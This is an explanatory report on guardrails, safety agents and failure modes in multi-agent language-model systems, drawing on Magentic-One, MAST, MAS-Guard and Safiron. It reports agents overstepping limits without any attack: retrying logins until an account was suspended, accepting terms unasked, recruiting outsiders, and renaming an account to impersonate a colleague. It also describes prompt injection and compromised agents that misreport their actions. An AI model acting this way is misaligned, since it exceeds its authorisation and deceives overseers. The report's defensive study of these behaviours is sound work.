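# Guardrails and safety agents in hand-built multi-agent AI systems, and which failures they catch

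## Hand-built agent systems and the places where a safety check can sit

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It can search the web, run code, edit a file or send an email, and it may take dozens of such steps to finish a task. Many developers now build teams of agents, in which one agent divides up the work and others do it. These teams act on real accounts and records, so a mistake or an attack can do lasting harm. To prevent this, developers have added checks that can stop or change what an agent is about to do.

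The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A call to a mail tool, for example, might include a recipient, a subject and a body. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that take actions, and other agents used as tools, so a request from one agent to another can be a tool call too.

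The harness, the program around the model, runs each tool call and passes the result back for the model's next step. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage the text the model sees; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. By that definition, a bare loop that runs whatever the model writes is not a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a harness more loosely, and closer to common usage, as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

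The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results in order. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Magentic-One, a hand-built team

In a team of agents, the planner breaks the task into steps and assigns them to worker agents, which carry them out. A planner that also directs the work as it proceeds is called an orchestrator. Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers released in November 2024, is old by now, but its designers documented its workings and failures in some detail. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an Orchestrator and four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents in a read-only viewer, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them.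 ComputerTerminal contains no language model and simply executes what it receives.

The Orchestrator works in two nested loops. In the outer loop, it writes a "task ledger" of known facts, facts to look up or work out, and educated guesses, then drafts a plain-language plan that assigns steps to workers. In the inner loop, it answers five questions every round: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes a limit (two, in the experiments), the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, reviews what went wrong and revises the plan. The workers then clear their memories.

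Fourney and colleagues describe the plan as a hint that neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, ran several copies of the same team in parallel and likewise treated the plans as high-level thoughts. This matters for safety because approving such a plan does not amount to approving the actions that follow.

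The system is hand-built in the sense that human developers wrote the roles, assigned the tools and decided that all work would pass through one coordinator, the Orchestrator, even though they left many decisions to it. In automated design, a search program proposes such arrangements. Microsoft's current developer toolkit still includes the coordinator pattern, and it requires little code. In the sample in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the developer names a researcher, a coder and a manager, gives each a sentence or two of instructions, and gives the coder a tool for running code. The developer also caps the run at ten rounds, three stalls and two resets, and leaves all other decisions to the manager. Microsoft cautions in its documentation that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

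Magentic-One's agents took risky steps during development even though no attacker was involved. When a misconfiguration prevented them from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In another test, they noticed that the forum standing in for Reddit was not Reddit and tried to go to the real site. They accepted cookie agreements and websites' terms and conditions without involving a human. In a few cases, they tried to recruit people to help by posting to social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body.

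Fourney and colleagues give no rates for these incidents, and the models involved, GPT-4o and o1-preview, are two years old, so we can't infer much about how often a present-day team of agents would do the same. But the incidents show that persistence on a legitimate task can be enough to lead agents to take an action nobody authorised. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes security, which concerns adversaries, from safety, which also includes honest error. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to do so.

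Fourney and colleagues first recommend close human oversight and least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task needs. They also want agents to know which actions are easy to reverse, which take some effort to reverse and which can't be reversed. Deleting files, sending emails and filing forms are hard or impossible to reverse, and the system should pause and ask a person before any costly or irreversible step. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, July 2025), a successor from much the same team, includes these checks. The user must accept the plan before anything runs, and the system asks the user again when an irreversible action comes up.

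Another Magentic-One experiment shows a limit of least privilege. When the researchers removed FileSurfer to measure its contribution, the remaining agents looked for an online PDF viewer instead. Removing a tool leaves the goal in place, and the agents' workaround may be less safe if the document is private.

### What counts as a guardrail

A guardrail is any check outside the acting model that can allow, change, delay or stop what the system does. A safety agent is a language-model agent that serves as a guardrail by reviewing or watching the other agents. Three other kinds of protection are also often called guardrails, and the Magentic-One incidents illustrate all three.

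Training shapes what the model tends to do. It is the likely reason the agents declined to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. A prompt instruction is text that the model reads and may or may not follow. The agents kept trying to recruit outsiders until the developers told them not to. A sandbox is a fixed boundary around where the agents run. Its network restrictions stopped their excursion to the real Reddit, regardless of what they had concluded about it. On other occasions, human observers acted as a guardrail by looking at a particular action and stopping it.

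Researchers do not use the terms "prompt instruction" and "guardrail" consistently, so the two are easy to confuse. *AgentGuard* (2026) presents a method for learning "execution guardrails" for coding agents from records of past misbehaviour. One rule forbids changing a failing test unless the user has asked to correct the test. Before the agent uses a tool, it loads the relevant rule into its context, the text it can see. The paper states that the rules do not intercept actions or change tool permissions, so under the definition above they are prompt instructions. They may still work well, but if the agent misreads a rule or an attacker persuades it to ignore one, nothing else blocks the action.

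Sandboxes are also distinct from guardrails. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats sandboxes and permissions as separate layers. The sandbox sets the boundary that the system can enforce, permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking, and either can fail while the other holds. For example, a container that keeps an agent away from the user's files doesn't stop the agent from sending an email it is allowed to send. Some mechanisms are borderline cases. Magentic-UI runs its browser inside a container, which is a sandbox, but it also keeps a list of permitted websites and asks the user before the agent leaves the list, which makes the list a guardrail. The caps on rounds and resets in Microsoft's sample, which Microsoft calls guardrails, only barely qualify, because they can stop a run but don't take into account what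 it is doing.

### Where a check can sit

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut et al., 2026), an Oracle paper on guardrails for agent teams, uses a small office task that shows where a safety check can sit. A user wants statistics for each department emailed to a named person. The planner asks a database agent to fetch the totals and a mail agent to send a summary. But an attacker has planted a line of text in the database that reads as an instruction, and an agent that obeys it may send private records to a stranger. An attack in which an agent treats material it reads as a command is called a prompt injection.

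The same task can go wrong without an attacker. The database agent might return each employee's record when the user wanted only totals, or the mail agent might choose the wrong one of two colleagues with the same surname. Either mistake sends private data to someone who shouldn't have it, with no planted text for a check to detect.

A check can sit at six points along the way.

| Point | What the check reads | What it might catch in the office task |
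|---|---|---|
| User input | The request, before any agent starts | A user asking for records they have no right to see |
| Plan | The steps and who will do them | A step that fetches individual records where totals would do |
| Message between agents | What one agent passes to another | Employees' names and salaries on their way to the mail agent |
| Tool call | The tool and its arguments, before it runs | A recipient the user never named |
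| Tool result | What comes back, before the model reads it | The planted instruction |
| Final reply | The answer to the user | Private details in the closing summary |

No single check covers the whole task. A plan check runs before the database is opened, so it cannot detect the planted text, and if the agents follow the plan only loosely, it cannot predict what they will do later. A check on tool results may find the injection but will pass a wrong surname. A check on the mail tool has access to the recipient, but can judge whether it is correct only if it also has the user's original request. A check on the final reply runs after the email has been sent, too late to stop it.

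Researchers divide the points where a check can sit in different ways. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) groups them into input guardrails, which cover user messages, tool results and stored memory, and output guardrails, which cover replies and tool calls. Kachuee and colleagues give a finer list of events that includes the first registration of a tool with an agent but has no separate entry for a plan. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the plan among its numbered points where a check can intervene.

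A developer can mistakenly believe that a guardrail covers a given point in the system. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's agent-building toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. An office team built with only these two guardrails would check the user's request and the closing reply, but not the email. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

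If an input check runs in parallel with the main agent to save time, as the same toolkit allows, the agent may already be working when the result arrives. The developer may also be unable to check some points. If the mail agent belongs to an outside company and exposes only its incoming and outgoing messages, the developer can check those messages but not the tool calls behind them.

### Responses and measures

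After a check reaches a verdict, the harness in Kachuee and colleagues' system allows the event, returns feedback so that the agent can correct itself, asks the user to confirm, or blocks the event. When checks disagree about the same event, the harness applies the strictest response, so the system doesn't need another model to arbitrate.

Feedback suits mistakes that the agent can repair. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when a check finds that a tool call lacks a required argument, it tells the agent which one is missing, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. If the agent runs out of retries, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a human, with the whole history attached. In OpenAI's toolkit, a request for human approval stops the run before the tool executes. The developer can store the run's state and resume it from the same place hours later, so nobody has to wait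 at a screen.

A fifth possible response is for the guardrail to rewrite the action. The *Five-Plane* architecture calls this "modify". In its example, a tool call contains a sensitive identifier, the check replaces it with a token, and the agent continues as though it had written the token itself. In the office task, a check could remove a column of salaries from the email and send only the totals. Rewriting lets the task continue, but it risks sending something that neither the user nor the agent intended.

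Tests of guardrails often use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the attacker achieves their goal, so lower is safer. False blocks are legitimate actions that the guardrail stops. Utility is how well the system completes legitimate tasks with the guardrail switched on.

Kachuee and colleagues report a false block in a workflow almost identical to the office task. A user asked for the departments of the five employees with the highest ID numbers and authorised emailing the result to an internal audit address. AgentDoG-1.5, a guard model that judges trajectories, allowed the database query but blocked the internal message carrying the answer. The mail agent still sent an email, which said the data were unavailable. The researchers scored the run's utility as zero, although a test that checked only whether the mail tool had run would have counted it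 as a success.

Attack success rate and utility have to be measured together, because a guardrail that blocks everything stops every attack but leaves the system useless. Kachuee and colleagues therefore look for the lowest attack success rate among guardrails that keep utility above a floor. They set the floor at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the utility of the same system with no guardrail. For one of their models, utility without a guardrail was 50.0% and the floor was 47.9%.

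The attack success rate counts a trivial leak the same as a disastrous one unless the test grades leaks by severity. It also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. If an agent accepts a website's terms on a user's behalf or emails the wrong colleague, the harm appears in these figures as lost utility, if at all.

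## The failure modes a safety check has to catch

To judge a guardrail, a developer first needs a list of failure modes, the distinct ways a system can go wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish a failure mode from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do. In the office task, emailing data to the wrong colleague is a failure mode. The risk is much greater if the email contains salaries rather than headcounts.

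*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in how a system goes wrong. A fault is the candidate cause, an error is the incorrect state it produces, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to do. For example, a planner might misread a request for totals as a request for individual records. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong step in the plan is the error. The failure occurs when the records reach someone who shouldn't have them, so a guardrail has to act before then.

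### Three sources of harm

Because the same failure can have different causes, *AgentDoG* (2026) and *ATBench* (2026) give each unsafe run three separate labels: the source of the risk, what the agent did wrong and the harm that followed. ATBench has eight sources, 14 failure modes and ten kinds of harm. Broader categories of source are enough for choosing guardrails.

Some failures are honest errors with no attacker involved, such as the mix-up over surnames in the office task. A harmful instruction may come from a user who wants records in order to misuse them, or from an attacker through a prompt injection. In both cases, the agent works normally and follows the instruction. An attacker who takes over an agent controls its prompt, memory or code, and the agent's reports may be false too. Microsoft (2026) lists agent compromise separately from injection in its catalogue of agent failures.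 *TrinityGuard* (2026) describes a "rogue agent" that sabotages the team's work while appearing to cooperate.

A check built to catch one source of failure can miss another. A check that compares each email with the user's request can catch a recipient chosen by mistake or planted by an attacker, but it will pass a harmful email that the user asked for. Asking the mail agent to explain an odd recipient may clear up a mistake, but the explanation can't be trusted if an attacker controls the agent.

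Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of ordinary question-answering and programming tasks to determine which controls could have seen and reached the error. Information-flow separation, a defence against prompt injection that keeps untrusted content from steering an agent's actions, would have reached 4% of the errors. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had overlooked would have reached 74%. These figures are judgements that Claude, a language model, made from the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

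*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) likewise separates an agent that misjudges an ambiguous instruction from one that hostile content manipulates. It cites two older tests. In ToolEmu, which simulated high-stakes tools such as banking, even the safest agent failed in potentially severe ways in 23.9% of cases, often because it acted on an assumption instead of asking. In InjecAgent, planted instructions worked on a GPT-4 agent about 24% of the time, and about 47% with a stronger attack prompt. Those rates are weak evidence about current models, but filtering out every planted instruction would not have prevented the ToolEmu failures.

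A failure's symptom alone doesn't show what caused it. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agent teams, links drifting from the task to four causes: hallucination, a malicious user prompt, an injection in outside content and poisoned memory.

### MAST, a catalogue of ordinary failures

Many later studies build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They count a run as a failure if the agents don't complete their task, so the taxonomy mostly covers unintentional errors.

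Six experts read 150 runs from five agent frameworks and noted what went wrong, without a list of failures in mind, which took each of them more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled five runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human annotators reached 0.79 on two systems outside the original set, one of which was Magentic-One. That figure is a better guide to how well the labels apply to new systems, because the annotators who reached 0.88 had settled the definitions together.

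OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. With worked examples in its prompt, it agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, found 77% of the failures they had marked, and was right about 83% of the failures it reported. Without examples, its kappa was 0.58.

| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
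| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), drifting from the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they show how the failures divide among the modes, not how many runs contain each one. Other papers often give an older split of about 42%, 37% and 21%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes to an analysis of just over 200 runs.

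Cemri and colleagues found that many built-in verifiers did little. In ChatDev, a software company simulated by agents, a chess program passed review because it compiled, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Adding a check of the overall goal raised ChatDev's task success by 15.6%. Their runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, but incorrect verification is still more common in failed runs than in successful ones with some newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%.

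A developer can't tell from a MAST label where to put a check. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs and traced it to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective briefs. A verifier would have had to check where a claim came from to catch a fabrication, and compare the current task with the one the user set to catch a corrupted handoff.

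They also found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The team usually changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back. A guardrail that only returns feedback could fail in the same way.

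MAST is also based on runs in which the agents shared an orchestrator and workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. When agents keep private records, as they would if an outside company ran the mail agent, some MAST failure modes no longer arise and new ones appear, such as an agent failing to discover what another can do.

### Failures of discussion, and a wider synthesis

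Agents that discuss a question can talk each other into a wrong answer. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks. Teams of open-weight models, usually three, five or seven, answered questions or wrote code over several rounds. The researchers built a catalogue of failure types from the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. They chose six broad categories in advance, then edited the finer labels that language models had proposed and sorted.

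Failures to recover from an error or a disagreement appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs, and faulty consensus in 83.4%. Coordination failures appeared in about 53%, misuse of tools or evidence in 45%, reasoning errors in 43% and poor communication in the narrow sense in 14%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a run can have several labels. To test the catalogue, three annotators described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed runs before seeing any labels. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the fine-grained labels.

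Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful runs and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures. But agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes, and agreed too early in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. The labelling prompt presupposed that something had gone wrong only for the failures, so only the large gaps mean much. Even so, the mistakes the team fails to correct matter more, and a guardrail that stopped a run at its first mistake would block most of the runs that end well.

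These teams debated answers rather than carrying out long tasks with many tools, so the percentages don't apply to the office task. The percentages are more relevant to a panel of safety agents that discusses whether to allow an action. Teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three, and they rejected correct minority answers more often.

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and merged the more than 60 kinds of error those papers named into six clusters: wrong tool calls, plans that break constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination, safety and security failures, and tests that don't measure what they should. No guardrail can catch the last, because it is a fault in the evidence. They call their work a narrative synthesis, not a systematic review, and acknowledge that another team might group the errors differently.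 Only two of the 27 papers focus mainly on safety or security.

Models tend to invent a missing argument for a tool call instead of asking the user for it. They also often satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them together. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4 met every constraint in only 0.6% of its plans.

### Harm from steps that are each harmless

Sometimes there is no faulty step to label. Skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for pairs of skills that are each safe alone but together provide a forbidden set of abilities. The paper calls these pairs candidates because whether an agent uses them to do harm depends on the model, the prompt and the surrounding software.

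*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that individually safe agents can form an unsafe team. In its counterexample, one agent sends a number and stops. The other requests a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise stops. Neither agent does any harm alone, so testing them separately would pass both. The paper therefore treats the team as a single larger agent. In one case it analyses, running the team for a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether it is safe, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

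Judging a guardrail by its rate of harmful steps can be misleading, as an experiment in *G-CARB* (2026) shows. One of the guards tested saw only the proposed step and kept the rate of harmful steps below a set limit. The average harm per run still exceeded the limit, and at three of the four settings reported it was the same as with no guard. *G-CARB* also includes 80 test cases in which private data leaks through a combination of steps, such as a private read followed by a public send. It matches them with 240 harmless cases, including private reads with no send and public sends with no private data. A guard that blocked every private read or every public send would stop the leaks, but it would also stop many of the harmless runs.

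### A working list

The following table combines these catalogues into eight failure modes, each with an example from the office task. The last column lists the checks whose input could reveal the problem, though they may still misjudge it.

| Failure mode | Example in the office task | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost constraint | The user asks for totals only, but the planner leaves out "only" and the database agent returns every record | Plan or message check that has the original request |
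| Invented detail | The query times out and the database agent makes up plausible totals | Message check that also has the tool results |
| Skipped or ignored check | The database agent warns that one department has a single employee, so its total is that person's salary, and the mail agent sends it anyway | Check on the mail tool call that has the earlier messages |
| Runaway repetition | The mail tool reports an error after sending, and the agent sends the summary five more times | Check on tool calls that keeps a count |
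| Overreach | The mail agent lacks access to a mailing list and changes the list's permissions | Check on tool calls |
| Harmful instruction obeyed | Text in the database tells the agent to send the records to a stranger | Check on tool results, or on the recipient in the mail tool call |
| Compromised agent | An attacker alters the mail agent's memory, and it copies every summary to an outside address while reporting normal delivery | Check on the actual mail tool call, but not one on the agent's report |
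| Harmful combination | One email gives a department's total pay and the next gives the total without its manager, which reveals the manager's salary | Check on tool calls that remembers the earlier email |

The modes can overlap, and one run may contain several. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a failed run had 2.9 MAST labels on average.

Lost constraints and invented details often arise when one agent hands work to another. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent read 100 of the MAST runs and repeatedly found that an error, a doubt or a constraint had disappeared at a handoff, and that the next agent treated what remained as an established fact or a finished step. A check that reads only the message may therefore find nothing suspicious, because the problem is what the message leaves out. *Maat* (2026) proposes rules to address this, such as requiring certain fields in every handoff and checking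 that names and other entities stay the same between handoffs, although it presents its match with MAST as conceptual.

In the larger of Wang and colleagues' two datasets, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. This favours checks on plans and early messages, but a check that early can't use evidence that turns up later.

The list leaves out failures of the harness, which can be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed Magentic-One runs and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the Orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human labels blamed an agent other than the Orchestrator in 21 of the 25. The filter was itself a guardrail, and it caused a new failure because the harness didn't handle the block properly.

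### Are these safety failures?

A critic could argue that developers who want to prevent harm should concentrate on attacks and leave the rest to ordinary debugging, because most of these failures concern reliability. MAST counts unfinished tasks as failures, and more than a quarter of its labels are for repeating steps or failing to recognize when to stop, which usually waste time and money. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system.

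But these runs took place in sandboxes, where there was little to damage. The same mistakes can do more damage once agents can change real records. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Measured by its task alone, the agent only failed to get the code. But it had also changed an identity record without authority, even though nobody had attacked it, and it never changed the record back.

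The objection is right about only some modes. Repeating a step is a nuisance if the step is a web search, but it costs someone money if the step is a payment. Losing a constraint is more often dangerous, because many constraints limit what an agent may do. A mode's frequency in MAST is therefore a poor guide to its danger. For example, withholding information accounts for only 0.85% of the labels, but an agent could withhold the fact that a file is confidential.

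In July 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, rather than deceptive ones. More capable models may make fewer unintentional errors, but Albayaydh and colleagues found that capability and safety improve only partly together. An agent that fills in every tool call correctly can still follow an instruction planted by an attacker, and its skill with tools then helps it carry out the attack.

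## Checking the planner's output before anything runs

A plan check reviews the planner's steps before any worker agent starts on them. At that point there is nothing to undo, and the guard can look at the whole sequence. The workers may not catch a bad plan themselves. A worker told to click a button or run a query often gets a single step and little information about its purpose, so it tends to carry out the step without reconsidering the goal.

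### Where agent teams fail to refuse

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (November 2025), Arora, Joel and colleagues gave harmful tasks to teams of agents and recorded which agent, if any, objected. They tested three centralised teams (Magentic-One, one built with the open-source framework LangGraph and one built with OpenAI's toolkit), two decentralised teams and a single agent. The tasks came from four benchmarks: AgentHarm (misuse of tools), SafeArena (harmful tasks on copies of real websites), RedCode (harmful code) and Agent Security Bench, or ASB (prompt injection). The main runs used GPT-4o.

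For the centralised teams, GPT-4.1 sorted each trajectory using a decision tree that starts with the planner. If the planner refused or gave a warning, the run either stopped there or continued regardless. If the planner didn't object but failed to write a valid plan, and the team went on anyway, the run counts as a planner failure. Otherwise the tree moves on to the workers, whose objections also either ended the run or had no effect. In the remaining runs, the team executed the task without any agent objecting.

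| Benchmark | Team | Planner's refusal ended the run | Worker's refusal ended the run | Run continued despite an objection or an invalid plan | No agent objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| AgentHarm | LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| AgentHarm | OpenAI | 87.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| SafeArena | Magentic-One | 3.1% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 66.4% |
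| SafeArena | LangGraph | 52.4% | 15.6% | 1.6% | 30.4% |
| RedCode | Magentic-One | 3.3% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 79.4% |
| RedCode | LangGraph | 4.3% | 13.6% | 1.4% | 80.7% |
| ASB | Magentic-One | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| ASB | LangGraph | 3.3% | 19.8% | 66.6% | 10.3% |
| ASB | OpenAI | 14.3% | 4.6% | 43.8% | 35.2% |

Most of the remaining runs ended in technical errors.

Arora and colleagues attribute much of Magentic-One's result to how finely it divides the work. Its Orchestrator gives the browser agent single actions, such as opening a website, which hide the task's purpose, while LangGraph gives its workers larger subtasks. The SafeArena figures only partly support this explanation. Workers stopped about 31% of the runs that got past the planner in Magentic-One and 33% in LangGraph, so about two-thirds of these harmful tasks went ahead without any objection in both teams. LangGraph's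 workers may have faced less obvious cases, since its planner had already rejected half the tasks, but the large difference between the teams was in how often their planners rejected tasks.

An agent's objection doesn't help if the harness continues the run. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator identified the task as malicious, but a worker that hadn't been given this assessment carried it out. Magentic-One has no explicit instruction to halt when the planner declines to write a plan, so it calls the next worker. In a LangGraph run, one worker refused and the orchestrator passed the job to another, which completed it.

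In 66.4% of LangGraph's runs on ASB, the planner produced no valid plan and the team continued without one. By a separate count, the team fully completed 75.6% of the attacks, so most of the completed attacks must have come from runs with no valid plan. A guard that waits for a plan to review would never have started in those runs, so the harness has to treat a missing plan as a rejection.

Workers do refuse when the harm is obvious from their own step. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, Magentic-One's planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but its workers stopped 82%. On RedCode, 99% of the runs went ahead with no objection from the planner or the workers. Both models are old by now. Every task in the study was an attack or a harmful request, so the results don't show how planners handle honest mistakes or how often they refuse legitimate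 work.

### What a plan check receives and returns

An outside guard can flag a risky plan even when the planner itself wouldn't refuse the request. It receives the user's request, a description of the available tools and the proposed steps. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of tool calls. Its guard labels the plan harmless or risky, gives a category of risk and adds a short explanation.

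Suppose the planner in the office task proposes to fetch every employee's record, add up the figures and send the result. The guard compares these steps with the request and returns a verdict of "risky", the category for privacy violations, and an explanation that the query fetches individual records when totals would be enough.

The harness then holds the plan. It can end the run, ask the user, or send the explanation back to the planner for another attempt. Guards that check single steps already use the last option. In *OSGuard* (2026), the harness doesn't run a rejected action, and the agent uses the guard's feedback to propose a new one from the same state. With a plan check, nothing has run yet, so a rejection loses only some time and computing. The revised plan has to go through the guard again, or the planner could put anything in it. MaMa, an automated search over agent teams, also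 produced a filter on the planner's output.

### Safiron and Pre-Exec Bench

Huang and colleagues trained Safiron, a guard model, specifically to check plans. Records of real harmful plans are scarce, so they built a program, AuraGen, to generate synthetic ones.

AuraGen starts from a description of a setting, its tools and any constraints. A language model uses this to write a plausible user request and a safe plan for it. A second step picks one of eight risk categories, such as privacy violations, financial loss or unauthorised actions, and inserts that risk into the plan in one of four ways:

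- It changes a single step into a harmful one.
- It replaces several consecutive steps with a harmful sequence.
- It cuts the plan off partway and adds a harmful ending.
- It replaces steps in the middle but keeps the original last step, so the plan still appears to finish the user's task.

In the office task, the last method could produce a plan that copies the salary table to an outside server and then emails the correct totals to the correct person. A guard that checked only the result would approve this plan.

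Inserted steps can make a plan incoherent, for example by deleting a file that a later step needs. A separate model therefore scores each altered plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense and whether the risk matches its label. A small classifier uses the scores to decide which plans to keep. AuraGen produced about 20,000 training examples, with a median of nine actions per plan.

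Safiron itself is a fine-tuned version of Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model. It first learned to imitate correct answers. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it received 1 point for recognising a harmless plan, 1 point for recognising a risky plan and naming the right category, half a point for recognising a risky plan but naming the wrong category, and nothing otherwise. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers about the same plan and compares each score with the group's average:

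advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores + a small constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the model becomes more likely to give the first, which named the right category, and less likely to give the last, which missed the risk. The middle two have no effect because their advantage is zero.

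The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. Going from three harmless plans per risky one to four risky plans per harmless one raised the detection rate for risky plans by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans often added only two to five points. Huang and colleagues settled on the four-to-one mix of risky to harmless plans.

A second model, the adapter, converts plans from different systems into one format before Safiron checks them. Planners write their steps as numbered lists, JSON, XML or other formats, and a guard trained on one format may perform poorly on another.

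To test guards, the researchers built Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open-weight models wrote the plans and inserted the risks. The researchers often used different models for the two jobs, so that a guard couldn't succeed just by recognising one model's style. Three reviewers checked each pair of plans, and only pairs that all three approved were kept.

| Guard | Correct verdicts | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans wrongly flagged (calculated) |
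|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | about 92% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | about 31% |

Huang and colleagues call the middle column "harmful detection precision", but their formula is for recall, the share of risky plans that the guard catches. Precision would be the share of flagged plans that are risky. The last column follows from the other two and the numbers of harmless and risky plans.

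Safiron identified the right category for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught, and its explanations scored 57.0%. If the planner has to use the explanation to repair the plan, a wrong explanation may lead it to change the wrong step, even when the verdict is correct.

GPT-5's false blocks may mean that it was overcautious, or that it found real problems in plans the benchmark counts as harmless. Safiron was trained on plans with the same four kinds of insertion, so it had learned what the benchmark counts as risky. The comparison shows that training a model for this task helps, but it doesn't show that Safiron, with 8 billion parameters, understands danger better than GPT-5.

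The benchmark also wasn't completely separate from the training, although Huang and colleagues describe it as strictly held out. The classifier that filtered AuraGen's plans learned from about 1,400 decisions to keep or discard plans during the benchmark's construction. The effect on the headline result is probably small, because the classifier received only quality scores and raised correct verdicts from 93.9% to 95.1% in a test with 4,000 training plans.

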